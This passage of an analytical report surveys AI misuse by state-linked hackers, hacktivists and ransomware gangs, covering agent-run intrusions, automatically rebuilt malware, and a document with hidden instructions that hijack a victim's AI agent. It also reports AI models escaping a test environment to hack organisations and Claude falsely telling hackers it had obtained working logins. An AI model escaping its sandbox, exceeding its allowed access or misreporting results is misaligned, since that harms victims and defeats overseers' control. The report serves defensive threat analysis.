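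The line between state-linked and criminal users is also less clear than it looks in the table. A gang that a state tolerates is still a proxy in Maurer's sense, even if it buys every key on a forum. For GTG-50020 and GTG-50021, though, Anthropic describes only crime. Their members speak Russian, but this does not show that the Russian state tolerates them, let alone directs them, and some people in GTG-50021 speak Ukrainian.

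## AI use by hacktivist groups and state-run hackers

### CyberAv3ngers

In October 2024 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian front that attacks industrial controllers. According to IntelFusions, the users had asked ChatGPT for controllers' default passwords and used it to draft scripts for the protocols these machines use. OpenAI thought at the time that ChatGPT had given them little they could not have got from public tools that don't use AI.

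By autumn 2026 the group seems to have moved from individual chatbot accounts to its own system. In October, Recorded Future, which calls the group GreenJuliett, found AI software on servers that the group's operators were likely using, including a gateway that puts several AI models behind a single interface. The operators also seemed to be hosting their own chat applications, built for Persian speakers. The group hides its traffic behind a network of servers, and the researchers saw servers in that network communicating with servers that host Claude.

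Many ordinary companies run gateways like this. Hackers probably use them because they can switch to another model when a provider bans them. Unless the group also runs the models on its own machines, some company still receives the requests and can log them.

Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude. According to Sabin, it also has not determined whether AI played a part in the October attacks on French refrigeration systems, or whether the group is preparing another attack. In late November, Recorded Future found servers that were "primed for use" but saw no new targeting. So a group with a well-documented state tie has probably set up AI tools, but nobody has yet publicly reported an attack in which it used them.

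IntelFusions reports that the group kept targeting industrial controllers until at least 30 October, and that between August and October it scanned or tried to break into firewalls in Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Recorded Future thinks AI shortens the slow parts of such a campaign, such as finding vulnerable types of device and writing scripts for them. The security company Claroty used about $6 worth of AI to recreate, in 28 minutes, the results of six months of manual research on the brand of refrigeration equipment that the hackers hit in France. Recreating known results is easier than getting them the first time, so an attacker would likely save less. Sean Tufts of Claroty, who gave Sabin these figures, thinks geopolitics explains more of the recent rise in industrial hacking than AI does.

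### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic could see much more of the group it calls GTG-20006, because the group worked through Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the operation. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the US and British governments say are part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

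Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. The hackers were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the maker planned to release next. They also used a separate platform for stealing email to take messages from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

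They also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used the access to reach guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had reported on the same method in July 2026. In North Africa, they took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority. This theft doesn't fit the focus on Ukraine and may have been opportunistic.

The hackers used AI at every stage. Claude helped them research targets, set up the servers for deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt and retested it. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran unattended on a schedule. People still chose the targets and otherwise intervened mainly to refine the automated workflows.

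Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because an attacker can now change malware faster than security companies can learn to recognise it. It qualifies this with "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware went unnoticed.

The evidence of AI use here is strong because it comes from the provider's own service. The evidence of a state tie rests on the hackers' methods, their choice of targets and one operator who speaks Russian. Anthropic names no officer or unit. Still, "suspected state-sponsored" seems a fair description, since few criminals would want a drone's parts list or the correspondence of Ukrainian diplomats.

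GTG-20006's use of automation, including to stay hidden, also complicates a sensible prediction by John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. He told CyberScoop in February 2026 that espionage services might not want the speed and scale of AI agents if they made an operation easier to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal groups more, on average.

### State-backed groups that Google identified

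Google's evidence covers more groups in less depth. In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in research, deceptive messages and malware development. By the time of its 8 September report, some state-backed groups were trying to build systems that could carry out several steps of an attack. The table draws on three accounts of the September findings: SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) and Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*.

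| Group | State tie | What it used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| APT42, or Calanque Ion | Backed by Iran, probably by the IRGC | Finding email addresses, translating, writing lures; more recently, developing attack infrastructure |
| Basin Castle | China-linked | Profiling targets, writing lures and malware, fixing commands that failed inside a network |
| APT24, or Ravine Castle | China-linked | Every stage from gathering intelligence to propaganda |
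| UNC6508 | China-linked | Running open-weight models inside victims' cloud accounts |
| UNC1069, or Midnight Neptune | North Korea-linked | Supporting cryptocurrency theft |
| UNC5792 | Russia-based | Searching Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities |

Google also described two Chinese groups that were trying to automate more of their work. One asked Gemini to help design a system that could examine a network and choose its own next step. The other queried several models to write attack scripts and fix errors, as parts of a pipeline meant to cover the break-in and what follows. Mitchell describes the first group as having "sought" to use Gemini and the second as "experimenting", so neither system is known to have worked against a real target. In November, Google reported that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

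Google reported in June that UNC6508 had spent several years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. After breaking into an institution's cloud account, the hackers install an open-weight model there, so the victim pays for the computing power and no model provider sees the requests. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's finding that the group is also researching vulnerabilities in AI models.

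The influence work is less impressive. APT24 used Gemini to write political propaganda and to research how to pass leaked data anonymously to journalists and influencers. Iranian operators had language models write detailed instructions for image generators, specifying lighting and skin texture, to make photographs of people who don't exist. Google saw faster translation and content production but no major improvement in what these operations could achieve. It had not seen anyone successfully run interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

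Google blocked the accounts it found. Its records are good evidence that the requests took place, but Google reports much less about their results. It links the groups to states based on its longer tracking of each one.

### Groups whose state ties are unsettled

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger team that included them.

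The team used Claude for several lines of work at once. Agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and Anthropic says one workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The team used its own lab to confirm several flaws in one major security product. Another thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including military doctrine, defence news and US government contract postings. A separate program then scored the material and wrote it up in the style of intelligence reports.

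The team targeted about fifty organisations. It took bulk student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The reports and the interest in foreign governments look like work for a state, but the team also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies, and Anthropic says the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. Intelligence services don't usually want their hackers stealing from domestic firms. The intrusions in China might have been practice, private crime or paid security testing. The leaked i-Soon documents showed a Chinese company hacking first and looking for a government buyer afterwards. Ambitious students could have had the same idea, but that is a guess, and Anthropic names no customer.

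Russia is also a target of AI-assisted hacking. F6, a Russian security company, counted nine "pro-state" groups that used AI against Russian organisations in 2026, after only isolated cases in 2025. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили ИИ за терминал* ("Hackers have put AI at the terminal"), lists eight: Mythic Likho, HeartlessSoul, GOFFEE, PhantomCore, Rezet, Eagle Werewolf, SkyCloak and AITencShell APT. The ninth is activity that F6 has not matched to any group. The targets included industrial and trading companies, government bodies and the military sector.

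F6's evidence varies a great deal from case to case:

- In February it found a malicious Mythic Likho script whose comments looked as if an AI model had probably written them.
- It found an open-source platform for AI-assisted hacking on a server connected with PhantomCore. The platform was not running during the campaign that F6 was investigating, so F6 could not tie it to that campaign.
- In October an unidentified group sent out a document with hidden instructions for any AI agent that opened it. The agent was meant to search the victim's computer and send back what it found. Here the attackers were trying to hijack the victim's AI, which is different from having a model of their own.

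The evidence for state ties is weaker still. Antipov does not say which state is behind any of the nine, and it is hard to see how F6 could know that unattributed activity is "pro-state". PhantomCore began by stealing and destroying data but later started encrypting victims' systems for money. Russian companies also have political reasons to blame foreign governments for attacks. F6's count is still useful because Western companies see much less of what happens inside Russian networks, but it does not prove that nine state units have AI programmes.

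### Hackers with no state tie shown

In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used stolen API keys to run a hacking campaign against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14.

The hacker used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Several AI agents scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings from other models under the hacker's direction. The hacker took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. They also stole a mailbox of 15,000 messages, data on party donors and members, and student applications, some from minors. Anthropic puts the total at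 12 to 26 gigabytes.

The hacker also built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows from these thefts and older breaches, and published it on the dark web. Anyone could use it to look up people affiliated with the political movement the hacker opposed. A few years ago, building it would have taken a small software team.

Anthropic reports no sign of state involvement in the case. Some governments would have welcomed the exposure of European parties' donor lists, but a shared motive does not tie them to the attacks. The case would belong on Healey's scale only if a government knew about the attacks and chose to ignore them, and nobody has suggested that.

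On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system monitored software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, then wrote attacks and launched them. Stolen data on one of the hackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The only clue Google gave to the hackers' identity was the Russian comments in their code, and it did not name a group or a state. Three weeks earlier, F6 had said that it had not yet recorded a fully autonomous attack in the wild.

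The Aurora ransomware group also speaks Russian. In August 2026 Gambit Security, a company in Tel Aviv, published an investigation based on a server that Aurora had left open to the internet. The server held records of one operator using Cursor, SpaceX's AI coding assistant, with a Claude model against ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May. According to International Business Times' *Russian Hackers Used SpaceX's AI Coding Assistant To Conduct Attacks* (2026), the operator gave the agent login details or an existing way into the network, then set it tasks, sometimes naming only a goal and sometimes specifying the tool. Reuters, which reviewed the findings, counted at least seven companies the group had breached, including a Belgian chemical firm.

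Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent did not always achieve its objectives. Few cases have better evidence of AI use, because the session logs come from the attackers' own server. Nothing published about Aurora ties it to a state.

### Why the four countries differ

Hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all use AI models to research targets, translate and write code. Beyond that, their uses seem to depend on what each government wants and what its hackers lack. None of these groups has explained its choices, so these reasons are inferred from the groups' targets and their requests to the models.

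The war in Ukraine dominates Russia's aims. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes a long fight there and tighter control of information before the September legislative elections. GTG-20006's thefts of drone technology fit the war effort, and UNC5792's monitoring of Telegram fits the control of information. Russian intelligence already had skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them do more at once. APT28's malware from 2025, which requested commands from a model as the malware ran, suggests that they also like to experiment.

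Chinese groups account for most of the publicly reported attempts by state-linked hackers to build automated attack systems. Trend Micro says the Chinese government is managing its rivalry with the United States while pushing for self-reliance in chips and AI, which may explain why UNC6508 targets AI research. China also has a large security industry in which contractors and students compete for work. A tool that searches many products or networks at once is valuable to people paid by results.

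Iran's industrial hackers have lacked specialised knowledge of the equipment they attack, and a model can supply some of it. An Israeli investigator told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment. This is one expert's impression, but it matches the questions that CyberAv3ngers asked ChatGPT in 2024. Iran's espionage groups instead need help writing to their targets. APT42, for example, depends on winning a target's trust, and a model gives it fluent messages in the target's language.

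North Korea steals to pay for its government, including its nuclear weapons. The North Korean group UNC1069 uses AI in cryptocurrency theft. Another, UNC2970, usually poses as corporate recruiters to reach people at defence companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the group used Gemini to profile valuable targets. Both kinds of work depend on impersonation, and a chatbot's fluency helps greatly with that.

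These comparisons partly reflect which users each company can observe. Google sees Gemini users and Anthropic sees Claude users. A country whose hackers ran only their own models would appear to outsiders to have hardly adopted AI.

### Patriotic groups and state units

Companies have published direct evidence of AI use, from accounts, malware or servers, for more than ten groups with an asserted state tie. There is very little such evidence for patriotic volunteer groups. The only hacktivist among Anthropic's cyber cases, GTG-50029, worked alone. The charges against CARR and NoName057(16) concern servers, payments and Telegram channels.

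Most claims about AI use by patriotic hacktivist groups are inferences about what they could do. More than 60 hacktivist groups that side with Iran organised on Telegram within hours of the first American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026, according to daily.dev's *Pro-Iranian Hacktivists Join Nation-State Groups in Targeting U.S., Israel, Others*. The security company CloudSEK warned that AI had made knowledge of industrial systems available to all of them, at a time when over 40,000 such systems in the United States were exposed to the internet. According to the Times of India's *How AI may have handed Iran’s proxies a map to US infra*, CloudSEK's researchers reasoned that since CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT without being especially sophisticated, volunteers with no state direction could do the same.

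They probably could, but CyberAv3ngers is a front for a military unit with salaries, targets and time, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what volunteers do on their own.

The best-documented use of AI by a proxy in the strict sense is for propaganda. The Wagner-linked operator in Bangui, whose account Anthropic closed, had Claude write politically weighted criteria for judging employees' articles. The operator scored the articles using these criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator used anonymous sources instead.

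Volunteers hardly appear in the record, probably for two reasons. Launching a DDoS attack with a program that someone else wrote takes almost no skill, so a model adds little. Companies also publish the cases they find most notable, as Anthropic says of its own report, so a volunteer who asks a chatbot to translate a boastful Telegram post is unlikely to be included.

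## AI use by ransomware and extortion gangs

Financially motivated criminals appear in the public record of AI misuse far more often than patriotic volunteers do. Extortion is repetitive work. For each victim, a gang has to search an unfamiliar network, work out which files matter, estimate what the victim can pay and write a believable threat. Chatbots could already help with the reading and writing, and from 2025 some criminals also used AI agents to carry out parts of the break-ins.

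### The 2025 cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic, which calls the criminal GTG-2002, thought the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' systems. Claude ran commands inside their networks, sorted the stolen records, read their financial documents to suggest how much to ask for, and wrote the ransom notes. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days. Claude also listed other ways to profit from each theft, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

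Anthropic concluded that one person with an agent could have the impact of a criminal team. The evidence that GTG-2002 used AI is strong, because the agent ran on Anthropic's own service. The comparison with a team is harder to check, because Anthropic gave no figure for how many victims the same person could handle without Claude and did not report whether any of the 17 victims paid. GTG-2002 kept a file of standing instructions that set out preferred attack methods, which suggests someone who already knew how to hack.

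GTG-5004, a criminal working from the UK, sold ransomware on dark web forums from at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed faults in it, without Claude. It judged the software capable but did not name anyone a buyer had attacked with it.

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for how much more a user achieves with a model than without one. A model mainly helped GTG-2002 work faster and attack more victims, whereas GTG-5004 could have made almost none of its product without one.

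In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given the Russian-speaking criminals it described anything they could not have got from public sources. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts whose user was developing malware to steal passwords and take control of other people's computers. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because evidence of the work appeared in a Telegram channel dedicated to those groups. The user, probably one Russian-speaking operator with several accounts, kept improving the same code over many conversations, and some requests required deep knowledge of Windows. ChatGPT refused the plainly malicious requests.

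OpenAI looked for knowledge that was otherwise out of reach, while Anthropic looked at how much work one person could do. A model that provides no such knowledge can still save a criminal weeks of work. OpenAI also could not see what happened to the code after it left ChatGPT. Anthropic had some evidence in one case, when malware that Claude had helped a Russian-speaking developer write appeared on VirusTotal, a public virus-scanning site, within two hours, in uploads from Russia, Britain and Ukraine.

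### A criminal zero-day

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when the attack begins. Several prominent criminals had together planned a mass attack on a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web browser. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the program's developers and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

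Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack. It based this on the exploit script, which was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and an invented severity score for a flaw that nobody had yet assessed. Google did not see anyone ask a model for help, and it does not think the criminals used Gemini.

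The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. The script would have looked the same if someone had found the flaw unaided and then asked a model to write it. Google Threat Intelligence Group relied on the type of flaw as evidence of AI discovery. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. Conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such contradictions, while models are good at noticing them. Human reviewers notice them too, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

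### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters. The clusters used different tools, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. Anthropic reports that in one case they went from first access to bulk theft at a business software company within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

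Some of the affiliates attacked software companies that hold other businesses' data. They breached one provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate case, an attacker used Claude to understand another software company's systems and build bulk-export tools, then took data from thousands of its customers.

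Anthropic also reports that the group stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company into paying. At an airline, the group reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic repeats, without confirming, the group's claim that it could control the chargers an energy company had installed in customers' homes. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

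The group gained much of its access through patient searching. A French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically scanned them for login details that developers had left inside. This person also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated that of the French national police.

It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI, because ShinyHunters was already known for very large data thefts and Anthropic gives no earlier timings for comparison. AI probably helped the criminals more with navigating unfamiliar systems than with speed. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand the network they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal and left it to work out where the valuable data was.

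### Attacks that agents ran

Anthropic could follow GTG-50014 through its own records, but incident responders, who examine victims' machines after an attack, have also found criminals using AI agents. In July 2026 the Dutch security company Northwave published *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain*, which describes a ransomware attack in which a Claude agent, under a criminal's control, did a significant part of the work autonomously. Northwave concluded that AI had made the criminal faster and had also opened several ways into the victim's applications. The Aurora operator, whose session logs Gambit Security recovered, used a Claude model in a similar way in April and May.

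The security company Sysdig concluded that an agent had carried out every stage of a ransomware operation it named JADEPUFFER, from exploring the network to deploying the ransomware, according to CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity*. The evidence is how the agent dealt with its own mistakes. Trend Micro reports that it issued more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code. When it could not log in to an account it had created, it found the fault, replaced the account and confirmed the new login, all in about 31 seconds. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), which reports an analysis by the security company NCC Group, points out that criminals have long automated their attacks, but a program that can find another approach when its first one fails is new.

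Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER an "agentic threat actor". The term is a little misleading, because somebody presumably started the agent and hoped to collect the ransom. The case also seems to conflict with Google's announcement in November of the first attack run by AI from beginning to end. Google may have a stricter test, since the system it found also decided for itself which newly fixed flaws to attack.

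### 3AM and the schools

In its study of the 3AM ransomware gang, Bitdefender tried to separate the human work in an attack from the automated work. In September 2026 a 3AM affiliate broke into a European school estate in the UK. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines. They also stole financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026).

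Baciu presented Bitdefender's findings in November in *3AM Hits European Schools*. He distinguishes attacks in which a model writes the malware, attacks in which people build the tools with a model's help, and attacks in which a model runs the intrusion by choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. He calls the schools case a hybrid because a person seemed to choose each task and a model seemed to retry the steps that failed.

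Bitdefender told the AI-generated commands from the human ones mainly by timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one detail 49 seconds after that, and after another 47 seconds rewrote the whole command for an older Windows tool. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction, but the rewrite came just as fast. Across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed. Moving on to a new task took minutes. The commands before the retries were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, which looks like a person reading the output and deciding what to do next.

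The commands contained other clues. The attacker tried to connect to the schools' backup software in a way that contradicted its manual, a mistake that Baciu considers typical of a model writing from memory. The scripts came in numbered revisions, labelled their output and left files to confirm that they had run.

To reach other schools, the attacker set up trusts, which let accounts from one network log on to another. The setup is fiddly and fails if one detail is wrong. Baciu thinks this kind of work suits a model that can read an error message and try again, though he presents this as interpretation, not a finding. Administrators rarely create new trusts, so defenders can easily set an alert for one. Otherwise the attacker relied on tools that come with Windows and a few public ones, none of them new.

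The timing evidence is clever but rests on only nine retries, and a person pasting in commands prepared beforehand could also work at a steady pace. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine and does not know which model the attacker used or where it ran. It could not rule out that a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network, and gaps of 40 to 101 seconds would fit that explanation quite well. In that case the model wrote the retries but a person still ran the attack, which is a smaller change in how gangs work than a model running the attack itself.

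Press reports were less careful about the extent of AI use. Woollacott (2026) wrote in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* that the attackers relied heavily on AI. Ofonagoro reported only signs of possible AI use, but under a headline that called the attack AI-assisted.

### The 84 per cent claim

Bitdefender had forensic evidence from the victims but could only infer that a model was involved, so any claim about AI's share of ransomware in general needs careful checking. The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) came from Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection and recovery for the systems that control employees' logins.

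*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, so the survey shows nothing about failed attacks. If AI helps attacks succeed, the sample would overstate the share of all attempts that use AI.

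Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* claims that 84 per cent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", but its summary does not define the phrase. CBS News reported the figure as a share of surveyed victims. The two measures are different because 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered more than one attack within a year.

In the same summary, 40 per cent of respondents reported an "AI-based" attack, and 44 per cent said that attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84, but Semperis does not say whether this is how it reached the total. If it is, more than half of the 84 per cent concerns attacks on victims' AI, which need not involve any use of AI by the criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group described such attacks in May, in which criminals broke into AI software and tried to get from there into victims' wider networks, for purposes that included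 ransomware. A total that combines these attacks with AI-written malware does not mean much.

The respondents also had no good way of knowing whether attackers had used AI, since an IT manager can see that a deceptive email was well written but usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) has the same weakness, and Proofpoint too sells protection against the attacks it asked about.

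Sophos, another security company, studied 661 critical cases that its own staff had handled in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Stopping Real-World Attacks*. Sophos found that AI had made deceptive messages faster to produce and more polished, but found no major change in attackers' behaviour and no fundamentally new techniques, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026). Responders can miss AI use that leaves no trace on a victim's machines, so the study does not measure AI's share either. It is better evidence about 2025 than the Semperis survey, but the sample ends before the 2026 cases in which agents did much of the work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

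### Gangs with ties to states

None of the companies that investigated these criminals reports a tie to a state. Anthropic describes GTG-50014 as financially motivated, and GTG-5004 worked from Britain. There are slightly stronger hints of a state tie for GTG-2002. The stolen material included export-controlled documents, which a foreign intelligence service might want, and Anthropic's mock-up of the criminal's instructions includes a request to communicate in Russian. But GTG-2002 tried to make money from the thefts, and Anthropic names no outside customer or sponsor.

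In January 2024 the French security company Intrinsec reported overlaps between 3AM and the remnants of Conti, the gang whose leaked messages mentioned the FSB. These overlaps do not show that 3AM has contacts in the FSB, and the affiliate who attacked the schools may never have dealt with the people who run 3AM.

Very little is known about AI use by the gangs with better-documented state ties. Conti's messages leaked in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The British account of Evil Corp's work for Russian intelligence covers the years before 2019, and there appears to be no public evidence that the gang has used AI since.

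Black Basta comes closest to being a documented case of a state-linked ransomware gang using AI. The security company Trellix analysed the gang's leaked chats in March 2025 and found that members used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, paraphrase text, rewrite malware in another programming language, fix code and collect data on victims. The evidence of AI use is good, because the members were writing privately to each other. But the evidence of a tie to the Russian state is largely the leader's boast about his contacts.

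Andariel, a North Korean state hacking unit, has used both ransomware and AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls it APT45, reported in May 2026 that the group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test attack code. Google thought Andariel could not practically have managed such a large collection of attacks without AI. In 2024 US prosecutors charged an alleged member with using ransomware against American hospitals and spending the proceeds on further hacking. But Google does not connect the prompts with any ransomware attack, and Andariel is part of the state rather than a criminal gang with state backing.

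| Group | Evidence that it used AI | Evidence of a state tie |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, GTG-5004, GTG-50014 | Strong: Anthropic's own records | None published |
| Users of the banned ChatGPT accounts | Strong: OpenAI's own records | None published |
| Criminals behind the zero-day | Good for writing the exploit, weaker for finding the flaw | None published |
| 3AM | Fair: timing and mistakes in the commands | Very weak: reported overlap with Conti |
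| Black Basta | Good: leaked chats | Weak: its leader's own claim |
| Conti | None: the leak predates ChatGPT | Moderate: leaked chats, statements by two governments |
| Evil Corp | None published | Strong: statements by allied governments |
| Andariel | Strong: prompts that Google reported | Strong: a unit of North Korean military intelligence |

The criminal gangs with the strongest evidence of AI use have the weakest evidence of state ties, and vice versa. This is partly because AI companies find misuse in accounts, while evidence of state protection comes from leaks, arrests and intelligence agencies, and can take years to emerge. Britain's National Crime Agency published its account of Evil Corp in October 2024, at least five years after the work for the Russian state that it described. If a Russian service began giving work in 2026 to a gang that uses AI agents, a similar delay would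 put the first official account in the early 2030s.

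## What provider threat reports can and cannot establish

The companies that run AI models supply most of the public evidence about hackers who use them, and outsiders can rarely check it. A provider's threat report is good evidence that somebody asked a model to do something, but much weaker evidence of how often people make such requests or what happened afterwards.

### How a report comes about

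The best-described example is an espionage operation that Anthropic found in September 2025 and disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests how dangerous its models could be, testified about it under oath in December. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

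Anthropic monitors the use of Claude with classifiers, programs trained to recognise harmful activity, and with rules that match known patterns. One of these systems prompted staff to investigate within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days they worked out how far the operation reached, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. They also passed technical clues to partners, including rival AI companies. Other cases start outside the company. For example, Anthropic investigated the Wagner-linked operator in Bangui after a tip.

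The provider then chooses what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so counting them would show little about what most misusers do.

The provider also has to decide how confidently to attribute an operation. Anthropic attributed the 2025 operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", without defining the phrase. For the Russian speakers who stole drone technology, it said only that its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, so that attribution relies on other people's work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says that one set of accounts probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The users of a second set wrote like people in China's public security system,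 but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. The users of the first set would count as contractors in Maurer's scheme, but those of the second cannot be placed in it.

### What a provider sees

A provider can read prompts, answers and uploaded files, and it knows when each account was active. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also cited stronger evidence, including overlaps with the infrastructure of known Chinese groups and a list of targets that would suit the Ministry of State Security.

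Investigators who can't see a group's prompts have a harder time establishing that it used a language model. In October 2025, the security company Volexity concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using such models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and warned that no single clue was conclusive.

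A provider can see only what happens on its own service, and groups often divide their work among several models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan "cyber special operations" with ChatGPT. The strategy behind those operations favours Chinese open-weight models run locally, which OpenAI cannot monitor.

How much a provider learns about results depends on the product. When a chatbot writes code, the provider usually cannot see what happens to it afterward. An agent reads the output of each command it runs, so the provider can often see whether a break-in worked. Even then the record can be wrong, because Claude sometimes told the 2025 hackers that it had obtained login details that turned out not to work. Anthropic's investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Providers usually cannot see whether a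 victim later paid a ransom or an intelligence service used the stolen files.

A provider can also have logs of an attack without noticing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its testing until staff found evidence in system logs on the weekend of 18 July. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then found similar intrusions by its own models, but only after it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Both companies were running the models themselves, and customers who are trying to hide are presumably harder to spot.

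### The 832 banned accounts

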